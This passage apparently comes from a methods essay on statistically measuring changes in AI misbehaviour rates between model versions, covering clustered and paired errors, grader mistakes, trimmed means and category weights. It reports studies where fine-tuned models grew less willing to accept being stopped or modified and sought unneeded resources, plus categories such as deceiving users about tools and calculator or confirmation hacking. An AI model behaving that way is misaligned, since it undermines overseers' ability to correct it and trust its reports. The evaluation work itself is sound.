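None of the nine rises in case A reaches the usual threshold of 1.96. They all point the same way, though, which a combined test can use. The only significant change in case A is the false one. Its z-score means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but cannot distinguish a change in the model from a change in the grader. (With only seven flags the approximation is rough, but an exact binomial test on the 42 flags gives an even smaller $p$-value, about 0.000015.)

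### Flags that are not independent

The formula treats every flag as independent evidence. If one user asks for the same forbidden story in twenty slightly different ways and the model complies each time, the grader adds twenty flags, but the evaluator has learned about only one user. If flags always came in groups of $m$, a count of $x$ would contain only $x/m$ independent events, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{m}$ times as large. With groups of four, the z-score of category 10 in case A would shrink from −3.9 to −1.9 and no longer be significant.

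Ordinary tests of language models have this problem too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered* standard errors, which economists and other social scientists have long used. Let $s_i$ be the score of reply $i$ (here 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise), $\bar s$ the mean of all $n$ scores and $c$ a cluster, meaning a group of related questions. The clustered standard error of the mean is

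$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

To calculate a clustered standard error, the evaluator adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. Miller found that, for Anthropic's models, this error was 3.05 times as large as the naive one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. Related questions do not always produce related errors, so the evaluator has to measure how strong the relation is.

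A more flexible remedy is to *resample* whole clusters. The evaluator draws users, or questions, at random with replacement, as many as in the original sample, and recomputes the log ratio from all the replies in those clusters. After several thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the results serves as the standard error. Resampling is convenient here because neither a log ratio nor a robust summary of ten log ratios is a simple mean, the case in which Miller considers it unnecessary. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered errors and corrected comparisons, and notes that every method in it is decades old. Its re-analysis of a public comparison of models found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

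Weeks can also be clusters, because live rates vary within a deployment, as OpenAI's did. A quick check is to compare the variance of the weekly counts with their mean, since the two should be about equal if traffic is steady and flags are independent. If a category averages 14 flags a week with a variance of 42, a standard error that assumes independent flags is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. Resampling whole weeks can account for this extra variation, but with only seven weeks to draw from, the resulting standard error is itself very uncertain. This problem mostly affects live rates. When both versions answer the same prefixes, an unusual week affects both, so part of its effect cancels.

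### What paired comparison gains

Shared prefixes can also reduce chance error, and the simple formula gives no credit for this. Let $b$ be the number of prefixes on which only the old version's reply gets a flag, and $c$ the number on which only the new version's does. For rare behaviours the standard error of the log ratio becomes approximately

$$s_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c}{x_{\text{old}}\,x_{\text{new}}}} .$$

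Prefixes on which both versions misbehave do not count toward $b + c$. In category 1 of case A, the versions have 100 and 120 flags. If no prefix leads both to misbehave, $b + c$ is 220 and the error is 0.135, the same as without pairing. If 60 prefixes lead both to misbehave, $b$ is 40 and $c$ is 60. The error then falls to 0.091 and the z-score rises from 1.3 to 2.0, although the versions still have 100 and 120 flags.

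Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, call the sum $b + c$ *churn*. They had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller OpenAI models and compared each model's answers before and after. On 49 questions about US hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini corrected 8 answers and got 9 wrong that it had previously got right, so 17 answers switched between right and wrong but the total changed by only one. On 42 instruction-following tasks, GPT-4.1 Mini corrected 12 answers and got 2 wrong that had been right. Dividing the net change by the square root of the churn gives z-scores of about −0.2 and 2.7. An evaluator who keeps only the totals cannot make this calculation, which is a good reason to store the grader's verdict on every reply.

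The benefit of pairing depends on how often the versions fail on the same prefixes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. *Prediction noise* arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and *data noise* arises because a sample of questions may happen to be easy or hard. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2 to 4.

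All of Wang's measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the benefit of shared prefixes is probably smaller for rare misbehaviour. If each version misbehaves on a given prefix only 2% of the time, both will seldom do so in the same run, so $b + c$ will stay close to the total number of flags. Shared prefixes are still worthwhile, but mainly because they rule out a change in traffic.

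Averaging over repeated replies to the same prefix reduces only one of the two kinds of noise, whereas sampling new prefixes reduces both. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending most of the budget on new questions. A developer with millions of conversations should generally use new prefixes, and an outsider with only a few hundred prompts should repeat them. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the noise between questions.

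The spread of results from rerunning the same prompts is only part of the error, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Wang gives the example of two models that answer true-or-false questions without any randomness and get 50 and 52 right out of 100. Every rerun would reproduce those scores, but another hundred questions could easily reverse the order. Messing notes that OpenAI reruns attempts at each problem in its system cards and has warned that the resulting intervals can be too narrow.

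### Errors in the grader

Missed cases cancel in the log ratio if the grader misses the same share in both versions, but false flags do not. Let $q$ be the share of replies that the grader flags, $p$ the true rate, $a$ the share of real cases it catches and $f$ the share of innocent replies it flags. Then $q = ap + f(1-p)$, and solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{a - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) cites their work. Even a tiny $f$ matters for rare behaviours. If one innocent reply in 10,000 gets a flag, 100,000 replies produce 10 false flags, so 35 flags in the invented category 10 would contain 25 real cases. If the real cases doubled to 50, the count would rise from 35 to 60, and the log ratio would be 0.54 instead of the true 0.69.

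Measuring an $f$ of one in 10,000 directly would take a very large number of human judgements. It takes far fewer to check a sample of the flagged replies from each version, estimate what share of the flags is correct, and multiply each version's count by its share. The corrected log ratio is then valid if the grader misses the same share of real cases in both versions, which is harder to check.

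The choice of grader also adds error, which more data does not reduce. Messing had three language models grade 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones.

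Collecting more data can make this problem worse. Messing found that once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the panel's average only 78% of the time. The larger sample had narrowed the intervals, but they were centred on the verdict of a single grader with a single prompt.

These figures give the error of a single score, but comparing two versions requires the error of the difference between their scores. If a grader is strict with both versions, the strictness largely cancels. The grader may still be stricter with one version than with the other, and Messing's analysis does not measure this separately. The evaluator can estimate it directly by having a second grader, built on another developer's model, judge the same replies from both versions. If the two graders' log ratios differ by much more than their sampling error, that is a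 sign that the choice of grader matters. The standard errors in the table do not account for this source of error, which is how a broken grader produced a z-score of −3.9.

### Categories that move together

Even correct standard errors for all ten categories are not enough to calculate the standard error of their average, because errors in different categories are correlated. A reply that invents a search result may be flagged for both lying about tools and fabricating facts. Some users provoke several kinds of misbehaviour, and the same language model often grades every category.

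If $C_{kl}$ is the covariance of the errors in categories $k$ and $l$, the indicator $S$ has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} w_k\,w_l\,C_{kl}.$$

With equal weights, equal standard errors $s$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, this becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{s^2}{K}\,\bigl(1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr).$$

For ten categories and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times what it would be if the categories were independent, and the standard error is 1.9 times as large. Adding categories helps less and less, because the variance can never fall below $\rho s^2$. At this correlation, even a thousand categories would give little more precision than three independent ones.

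Resampling also provides the covariances. The evaluator draws whole users or prefixes as before, but recomputes all ten log ratios from each draw and then calculates how they vary together across draws. Resampling each category separately would lose the covariances. The estimates are reliable with thousands of users to draw from, but not with only seven weeks, because seven observations cannot determine the 55 variances and covariances of ten categories. The usual remedy is to shrink the estimated correlations towards zero or a common value, which makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

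### Comparing a model with itself

A null test checks many of these assumptions at once. One model version responds to the same prefixes twice, so all true log ratios are zero. If the z-scores from repeated null tests have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the standard errors are too small and should be multiplied by 1.5.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a single-author preprint from October 2026, is built around this idea. It covers only two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on *self-interest*, meaning whether a model declines resources or powers that its task does not need, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question came in six paraphrases. The study also used 35 plainly harmful requests from a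 public benchmark.

Another language model judged whether each answer was aligned, with hedged answers counting as not aligned. To check this grader, Kaplan labelled just 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60. The grader agreed with these labels 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position.

Each of 40 configurations (a model with particular training and settings) answered all the questions twice. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. It did so in 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. These results are encouraging, but 40 comparisons are not many. Even if the intervals were wrong 10% of the time, there would be a 22% chance of seeing two or fewer errors in 40 comparisons.

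Readings of the same unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. The null test missed these differences because a rerun in the same session cannot reveal them, just as it cannot reveal data noise. An evaluator should therefore run both versions side by side and spread some null tests over different days and machines.

Kaplan then found that, in six of the self-interest comparisons, the grader accounted for 2 to 16% of the noise and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96%. When the grader scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Kaplan measured how much one grader disagrees with itself, whereas Messing measured how much different graders disagree with each other, so the two results are compatible. Kaplan's result suggests that scoring the same replies again with the same grader is a poor use of money. The similarity of the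 paraphrases mattered more, since it multiplied the variance by up to three.

### The smallest detectable change

A result of "no change" is of little use unless you know how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan reports the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest true change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 needed to reach the threshold and the 0.84 needed to limit the chance of falling below it to 20%. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

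On self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. On the short set of harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a ten-point fall in the refusal rate would usually not be statistically significant.

The same rule applies to log ratios. In the invented data, category 3 has a count of 200 and a standard error of about 0.10 when nothing changes. Its smallest detectable log ratio is 0.28, a rise of about a third. Category 8 has a count of only 30, which would have to roughly double for the change to be detectable. To detect a rise of 20% in any single category, the evaluator needs about 470 flags from each version, which for category 8 would take about 1.6 million replies. Kaplan makes a similar calculation for published rates of misalignment in open models, which are often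 below 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, but some studies take all their replies from as few as eight questions.

### Known doses of harmful advice

To test whether the method detects real changes, Kaplan trained copies of both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each of these with a copy trained only on correct answers. This matters because training on correct advice can itself change behaviour. With reasoning off, such training lowered Qwen's refusals of harmful requests by 31 points, although Kaplan had not planned that comparison and calls it exploratory.

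| Change in aligned answers on self-interest, percentage points | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At the 75% dose, the same trained model had shifted by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. The 1-point shift is below the smallest detectable change, and Kaplan's interval for it lies within 3 points of zero. The 30-point estimate is less precise, with a 95% interval from 21 to 40, and two later runs without reasoning gave 21 and 23. The difference between the two conditions is still very large. Kaplan also read the model's internal activations, and at this dose the reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way towards that of the fully harmful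 copy. An evaluator who tested the model only with reasoning on would have had a precise measurement but missed the change.

How much of the change reasoning seems to hide depends partly on the scale. The share of answers that were *not* aligned rose from 3.4% to 15.5% at the 100% dose with reasoning on, and from 12.2% to 55.2% with it off. The second rise is more than three times the first in percentage points, but both are about 1.5 as log ratios, so reasoning lowered the rate of bad answers by roughly the same factor in the harmed and unharmed copies. At the 75% dose the log ratios are about 0.3 with reasoning on and 1.25 with it off, so the change looks smaller with reasoning on whichever scale is used.

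The study began by testing Qwen, with reasoning on, on 47 questions covering seven dimensions of behaviour. The copy trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall than its comparison, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so there was no detectable overall change. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. Kaplan chose these two dimensions after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate effects, and therefore wrote new questions for the main experiments. Self-interest fell by 12 points on the new questions. The fall in acceptance of oversight, already borderline in the preliminary run, shrank to about 3 points with reasoning on and was not robust.

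The overall score had little chance of detecting this. Its interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the smallest change it could detect was about 7.6 points. If seven dimensions count equally, falls of 18 and 16 points in two of them lower the average by only 4.9 points.

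## Combining the changes so that outliers do not dominate

In case A of the invented data, nine of the ten behaviours became 10 to 25% more common, yet the plain average of the ten log ratios is −0.02, which corresponds to a 2% fall. The nine rises add 0.141 to the average, and category 10, whose grader broke, subtracts 0.161.

A single category can shift an average by any amount. Any fall of more than about 75% in category 10 would cancel the other nine rises. If the broken grader had missed every case, the count would have gone from 35 to zero, making the smoothed log ratio −4.26 and the average about −0.29. The evaluator would then report that misbehaviour had fallen by a quarter. Statisticians have several summaries that limit this effect, most of them decades old.

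### Summaries that limit the pull of one category

These summaries are easiest to follow with the log ratios of case A in ascending order: −1.61, 0.10, 0.10, 0.14, 0.14, 0.17, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22.

The *median* is the middle value or, with an even number of values, the average of the two middle ones. Here it is 0.153.

To compute a *trimmed mean*, the evaluator drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping −1.61 and 0.22 leaves eight values that average 0.148, a rise of 16%. An *interquartile mean* is a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the values from each end. A quarter of ten is 2.5, so the evaluator drops two values from each end and gives the next one half weight, which yields 0.150.

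For a *Winsorized mean*, the evaluator keeps all ten categories but replaces each extreme value with its nearest neighbour. Here −1.61 becomes 0.10 and 0.22 becomes 0.20. The average is again 0.148.

The *Huber estimate* treats values near the centre as a mean does and limits the influence of the rest. It is the number $m$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\psi(\hat d_k - m) = 0, \qquad \psi(u) = \max\bigl(-c,\ \min(u, c)\bigr).$$

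The limit $c$ ensures that a category further than $c$ from the centre has no more influence on the solution than one exactly $c$ away. Without it, the solution would be the plain mean. A common choice for $c$ is 1.345 times a robust measure of spread, namely 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. In case A, that gives $c = 0.076$. Only category 10 lies beyond the limit, so $m = (1.405 - 0.076)/9 = 0.148$, where 1.405 is the sum of the nine rises.

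This $c$ is small because the nine invented rises lie closer together than expected from their standard errors. Real changes would scatter more. With $c = 0.2$, which is nearer to the noise in a single category, the estimate would be 0.134.

### Breakdown point and efficiency

The *breakdown point* of a summary is the largest share of values that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the summary arbitrarily wrong too. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single bad value can move it by any amount. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of ten values withstands one bad value, but two on the same side can move it by any amount. The median of ten values withstands four bad ones, and its breakdown point approaches 50% as the number of categories grows.

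When nothing is wrong with the data, a robust summary varies more than the mean. Its *efficiency* is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the robust summary, usually calculated for independent, normally distributed values with the same centre and spread.

| Summary | Case A | Bad values out of ten it withstands | Efficiency with ten clean values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.020 | 0 | 100% |
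| Trimmed mean, one value dropped from each end | 0.148 | 1 | 95% |
| Winsorized mean, one value replaced at each end | 0.148 | 1 | 96% |
| Interquartile mean | 0.150 | 2 | 86% |
| Huber estimate | 0.148 | 4 | about 95% (large samples) |
| Median | 0.153 | 4 | 72% |

An evaluator who uses the median of ten clean values needs about 38% more replies to match the precision of the mean. In large samples, the median's efficiency falls to 64% of the mean's. Averaging the values after dropping the highest and lowest reduces efficiency by only about 5% and protects against a single broken grader.

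Behaviour categories probably don't meet this calculation's assumptions. Even if every grader works, a category with 30 flags has a much noisier log ratio than one with 200. Bryan, Cecchetti and Wiggins (1997), in *Efficient Inflation Estimation*, point out that a mixture of normal distributions with different variances has *fat tails*, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution. They simulated samples of 250 values, nine tenths of them from one normal distribution and the rest from a wider one. As the tails grew from normal (a kurtosis of 3) to very fat (a kurtosis of 30), the trim that gave the most precise mean rose from zero to 16% at each end. They caution that this result applies only to the distributions they simulated, and that they know of no general formula for the best trim.

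The breakdown point concerns errors of unlimited size, but in practice many errors are no larger than the real changes around them. For example, Williams and colleagues published live rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their mistaken first figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts would have changed that category's log ratio from 0.19 to 1.47. Here are four summaries of the changes in the twenty live rates, weighting each rate equally.

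| Summary of twenty log ratios | Correct rate | Wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.146 | 0.210 |
| Trimmed mean, two values dropped from each end | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| Median | 0.154 | 0.154 |

With the correct rate, all four summaries show a rise of between 13 and 18%, because large rises and large falls roughly balance. The wrong rate moves the trimmed mean almost as far as the plain mean. Trimming removes the false value of 1.47, but calculator hacking, at 1.16, is then no longer trimmed. The median does not change because fabricated facts were already in the upper half. So a light trim protects against a grader that collapses, but much less against a mistake the size of an ordinary large change.

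### Trimming when categories have different weights

If some categories have more weight than others, dropping one category from each end no longer removes equal weight from both. The evaluator should instead sort the categories by their log ratios and cut a fixed share $g$ of the total weight from each end. Economists trim price changes this way, using each product's share of spending as its weight.

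Let $\hat d_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th smallest log ratio, $w_{(i)}$ its weight, and $W_{(i)}$ the sum of the weights up to and including it. The category keeps the weight

$$v_{(i)} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(W_{(i)},\,1-g\bigr) - \max\bigl(W_{(i-1)},\,g\bigr)\Bigr),$$

and the weighted trimmed mean is

$$\frac{1}{1-2g}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_{(i)}\,\hat d_{(i)} .$$

When a cut falls partway through a category's weight, the category keeps the part that isn't cut. A small example uses five of the invented categories from case A, with invented weights, and cuts 20% from each end.

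| Invented category | Log ratio | Weight | Weight after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.61 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |

Trimming removes all of category 10 (weight 0.15) and half of category 8 (weight 0.05) at the lower end, and all of category 7 at the upper end. The remaining weight is 0.60, and the trimmed mean is $(0.05 \times 0.095 + 0.30 \times 0.140 + 0.25 \times 0.182)/0.60 = 0.154$. The weighted mean without trimming is −0.10. The weighted median is the log ratio at which the cumulative weight first passes one half, which is category 2's value of 0.14.

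When categories have unequal weights, the breakdown point is a share of the total weight rather than a number of categories. If category 10 had been given a weight of 0.30, a third of that weight would have remained after the 20% cut and lowered the result by about 0.27. The categories an evaluator considers most severe may well have the largest weights, and a faulty grader does the most damage in those categories.

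A category with a large weight can also dominate the median. In *Measuring Core Inflation*, Bryan and Cecchetti (1994) found that shelter, which had 28% of the weight in US consumer prices, was the median item in nearly half of the months from 1967 to 1992. An evaluator who gives one category a similarly large weight would often report little more than the change in that category as the overall median.

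### How economists trim inflation

Inflation is a weighted average of many price changes, and a few of them are often extreme. US petrol prices rose by more than 21% in March 2026. The consumer price index rose at an annual rate of 12.6% that month, but Rupert (2026), in *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean*, calculated a trimmed mean of 2.4% and a median of 2.8%. When petrol prices fell in June, the index fell at a rate of 4.0%, while the trimmed mean rose at 0.6%.

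The usual alternative is "core" inflation, which leaves out food and energy every month. Rupert objects that this requires someone to decide in advance where the noise will come from, whereas a trimming rule removes whatever is extreme that month. Evaluators face the same choice with behaviour categories. They could permanently exclude those with a record of erratic graders, but in case A nobody expected the grader for category 10 to break.

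Bryan and Cecchetti compared these measures on 36 components of the consumer price index. Their trimmed mean left out 15% of the weight in total, the share that gave the smallest month-to-month variance. Its standard deviation was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the full index and 3.3 for core inflation. From 1980 on, the weighted median was the best of the four at predicting average inflation over the next one to five years, though all of them had large errors.

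Low variance is a weak criterion for choosing a trim, since a summary that never moved would have the lowest variance. Bryan and colleagues therefore chose the trim that came closest to a 36-month moving average of actual inflation. For consumer prices, cutting 9% from each end worked best and reduced the typical error by nearly a quarter. For producer prices, the best cut was 45% from each end, which is almost a median, even though the two sets of price changes had similarly fat tails on average. There is little reason to expect either percentage to suit behaviour categories.

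The two best-known trimmed-mean inflation measures also cut different amounts. According to Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates?*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland removes 8% from each end of the consumer price index, while the Dallas bank removes 24% from the bottom and 31% from the top of the personal consumption expenditures index. The Dallas bank set its cuts using data from 1977 to 2009. Extreme price falls in those years were usually larger than extreme rises, so an even trim would have overstated inflation on average.

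### Whether the discarded prices carried the signal

In his discussion of Bryan and Cecchetti's paper, the economist Stephen Zeldes complained that they had an answer, the trimmed mean, without a clear question. Their argument for trimming assumed that lopsided price changes produce only temporary movements in inflation. Zeldes replied that lasting shocks could also cause lopsided price changes, and that removing those changes would then be misleading.

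Rupert repeats an example from Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who imagined an economy with three goods. In each period a different good has a sharp price rise. A trimmed mean removes that rise every time and gives an inflation rate of 2% when it is really 3%. Something similar could happen with language models if each new version had a bad regression in a different behaviour. The trimmed mean would show no deterioration from one version to the next, however many versions the developer released.

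Rupert tested whether this happens in US consumer prices by rebuilding the Cleveland measure from its 45 components over 172 months. If the discarded prices contained early information about the trend, the gap between the full index and the trimmed mean should have helped to predict the trend, but it did not. Over the last three years of the data, the two measures averaged 3.02% and 3.01%. Trimming roughly halved the monthly noise, from a standard deviation of 3.4 points to 1.8.

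The Dallas measure did worse when conditions changed. In 2021 extreme price rises became larger than extreme falls, but the fixed cuts still removed more from the top. Ordinary and core inflation passed 3% in April, but the trimmed mean did not until November. In 2026, after tariffs had pushed up the prices of many goods, Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie warned in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases* that their own bank's measure might again be too low. They found that the trimmed mean had almost no value for predicting future inflation in periods when large rises outweighed large falls. Waller (2026), in *Monetary Policy at a Crossroads*, cites their warning as a reason alternative inflation measures can disagree.

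The three Dallas economists later reset the cuts using data going back to 1967. *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge* (Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie) reports that the best cuts were 19% from the bottom and 20% from the top. On data from after the calibration period, the new version tracked the trend only slightly better than the old one, with a typical monthly error of 0.068 points instead of 0.070. Yet in June 2026 the new version put inflation at 2.6% and the old one at 2.2%. The choice between them therefore matters for a decision made today, even though their past accuracy is almost the same. Atkinson advised looking at many measures, according to Miami Herald's *Fed Chair Warsh's preferred inflation measure is cooling*.

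These economists have decades of monthly data and a long-run average to aim at, while an evaluator of language models may have fewer than ten comparable versions from a developer. That is too little history to justify trimming more from one end than the other. Trimming a small, equal share from both ends, fixed before the results are known, seems safer, and the evaluator can use null tests to check that it reduces noise.

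The analogy is also weaker than it looks because an extreme price change often reverses within months, as the one in petrol did, while a model that has begun to deceive users about its tools will keep doing so until the developer changes it. Economists discard extremes mainly because removing temporary changes brings the summary closer to the trend. That reason applies to extreme results caused by chance or faulty graders, but not to those caused by real changes in the model.

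### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had a similar problem when summarising game scores. They usually scale each score so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. On one benchmark of 55 Atari games, two systems scored above 50 on a single game, *James Bond*, and that game dominated their averages. Many papers reported the median score across games instead, but a system can score zero on nearly half the games without affecting its median.

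Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how reliable such summaries were. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to imitate the usual practice of reporting three to twenty runs. The medians varied so much that different runs could have reversed some published comparisons. A precise median required 50 to 100 runs, far more than most laboratories could afford.

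Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean across all runs and games together. To compare it with the median, they took two sets of runs from the same algorithm and artificially raised the scores in one. With medians, a 25% improvement became clear only with 25 runs per set, and a 10% improvement only with 100. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs. The order of some algorithms still depended on which summary they used, so they also recommended plotting the whole distribution of scores.

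Others adopted the method. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for both learning curves and final scores, with intervals from 2,000 resamples. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies it to only three runs. Cutting a quarter from each end of three values removes three quarters of the lowest and of the highest, which leaves

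$$\frac{0.25\,R_1 + R_2 + 0.25\,R_3}{1.5}.$$

Each extreme run still has a sixth of the weight, so a single outlier can shift this summary by any amount. With so few values to trim, a method described as robust may not protect against outliers.

An interquartile mean of log ratios leaves out the behaviours that changed most, which are often the ones an evaluator is looking for. This differs from an interquartile mean of game scores, which leaves out a system's best and worst results regardless of how much they changed since the last version.

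Agarwal and colleagues' method for calculating uncertainty applies more directly. They resample the runs within each game but keep every game in the set. For a behaviour indicator, the evaluator would keep all ten categories, resample users or prefixes as before, and sort and trim again in every resample. Calculating a standard error from the eight categories left after the first trim, as if they were fixed in advance, would be wrong because another sample might have led to different cuts.

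### When the outlier is the real change

In case B, nine behaviours stay the same and the tenth triples. The plain mean is 0.110, a rise of 12%. The trimmed mean, the Winsorized mean, the interquartile mean and the median are all zero. The Huber estimate with the usual limit is also zero, because nine identical values have no spread and $c$ becomes zero. With a fixed limit of 0.2, it would be 0.022. A developer who looked only at a robust indicator would miss the change.

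This is the main objection to robust summaries, and a better formula cannot remove it, because the numbers would be the same whether the outlier came from a real change or a measurement error. Both cases have nine values close together and one far away. If the grader in case B had started to flag innocent replies, zero would be the right answer. If the fall in category 10 in case A were genuine, the developer would have fixed a serious problem, and the trimmed mean would leave out that improvement.

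We also cannot infer an outlier's cause from its size. Among the twenty live rates, the recording error for fabricated facts would have produced a larger log ratio than the real rise in calculator hacking. The largest log ratio was 1.63, for extremism, but the old rate was based on about two flags in 200,000 replies, so chance could account for much of the change.

Trimming the two highest and two lowest of those twenty live changes removes extremism and calculator hacking at the top, and evaluation awareness and confirmation hacking at the bottom. The evaluator should publish the list of trimmed categories with the indicator, including each category's counts, log ratio and weight, and then examine every entry.

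Comparing the plain mean with the trimmed mean is a quick check for outliers. The two means differ by 0.17 in case A and 0.11 in case B. A small difference doesn't rule out outliers, though. For the twenty live rates the difference is only 0.02, even though six behaviours became more or less common by a factor of more than 2.5.

For category 10, a good first check is to run the current grader on the old version's stored replies. If it flags about 7 of them instead of 35, the grader has changed. If it still flags about 35, the evaluator has to look at the new version's replies, preferably by using a second grader and having people read some of them.

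Once the evaluator confirms that a grader broke, the best remedy is to repair it and regrade both versions. If that is impossible, they can leave out only category 10 and average the other nine, which gives 0.156 in case A. This is slightly higher than the trimmed mean, which drops the largest genuine rise along with the false fall. If the change is real, as in case B, the evaluator should report it beside the indicator as a separate finding, even when the indicator is zero.

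## Choosing how much each category counts

The weights can decide whether the indicator rises or falls. In case A of the invented data, nine categories have an average log ratio of 0.156, and category 10 has a log ratio of −1.61. If the nine share their weight equally, the weighted mean is positive when category 10 has less than about 9% of the total weight and negative when it has more. Trimming limits the effect of extreme values, but the remaining categories still need weights.

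Evaluators can base the weights on how bad each behaviour is, how often it occurs, how precisely they have measured it, or how the categories are correlated. The results below come from applying four common weighting schemes to the invented data. The z-scores assume that errors in different categories are independent.

| Weights (invented data) | Weight of category 10 | Case A: indicator (z) | Case B: indicator (z) |
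|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | −0.020 (−0.3) | 0.110 (2.0) |
| Severity, category 10 counting five times as much as any other | 36% | −0.474 (−3.1) | 0.392 (5.0) |
| Frequency | 4% | 0.090 (1.9) | 0.044 (0.9) |
| Precision | 1% in A, 6% in B | 0.139 (3.0) | 0.065 (1.4) |

In case A the same ten counts yield anything from a fall of 38% to a rise of 15%.

### Equal weights and severity weights

Equal weights, $w_k = 1/K$, suit an evaluator who wants to know how the average category has changed and has no good reason to rank the categories. The result depends on how someone drew up the list of categories, as when OpenAI merged hate and harassment. Eleven of the twenty categories that OpenAI tracked in ChatGPT are kinds of disallowed content, so equal weights give disallowed content 55% of the total weight. With equal weights, a doubling of sexual content involving minors also counts only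 as much as a doubling of needless requests for confirmation.

Few safety tests take severity into account. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore how bad each failure is. The usual way to include severity is to have several experts distribute points among the categories. If category $k$ receives $h_k$ points on average, its weight is

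$$w_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_j h_j}.$$

The experts need to know what their points will do. Because the indicator averages logarithms, giving category 10 five times the weight of category 1 means that a doubling of category 10 counts as much as a 32-fold rise in category 1 ($2^5 = 32$). Probably few experts who say "five times as bad" have that in mind. They may mean that a single incident does five times as much harm. In that case total harm is the sum of $h_k\,p_k$ over the categories, and for small changes its proportional change is a weighted mean of the log ratios with

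$$w_k = \frac{h_k\,p_k^{\text{old}}}{\sum_j h_j\,p_j^{\text{old}}}.$$

Under this reading category 10 would get 17% of the weight instead of 36%.

Severity weights give the most influence to behaviours that may have the fewest flags. This helps in case B, where the real tripling of category 10 produces a clear alarm, but in case A the broken grader produces a false improvement that looks just as clear.

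### Frequency weights and precision weights

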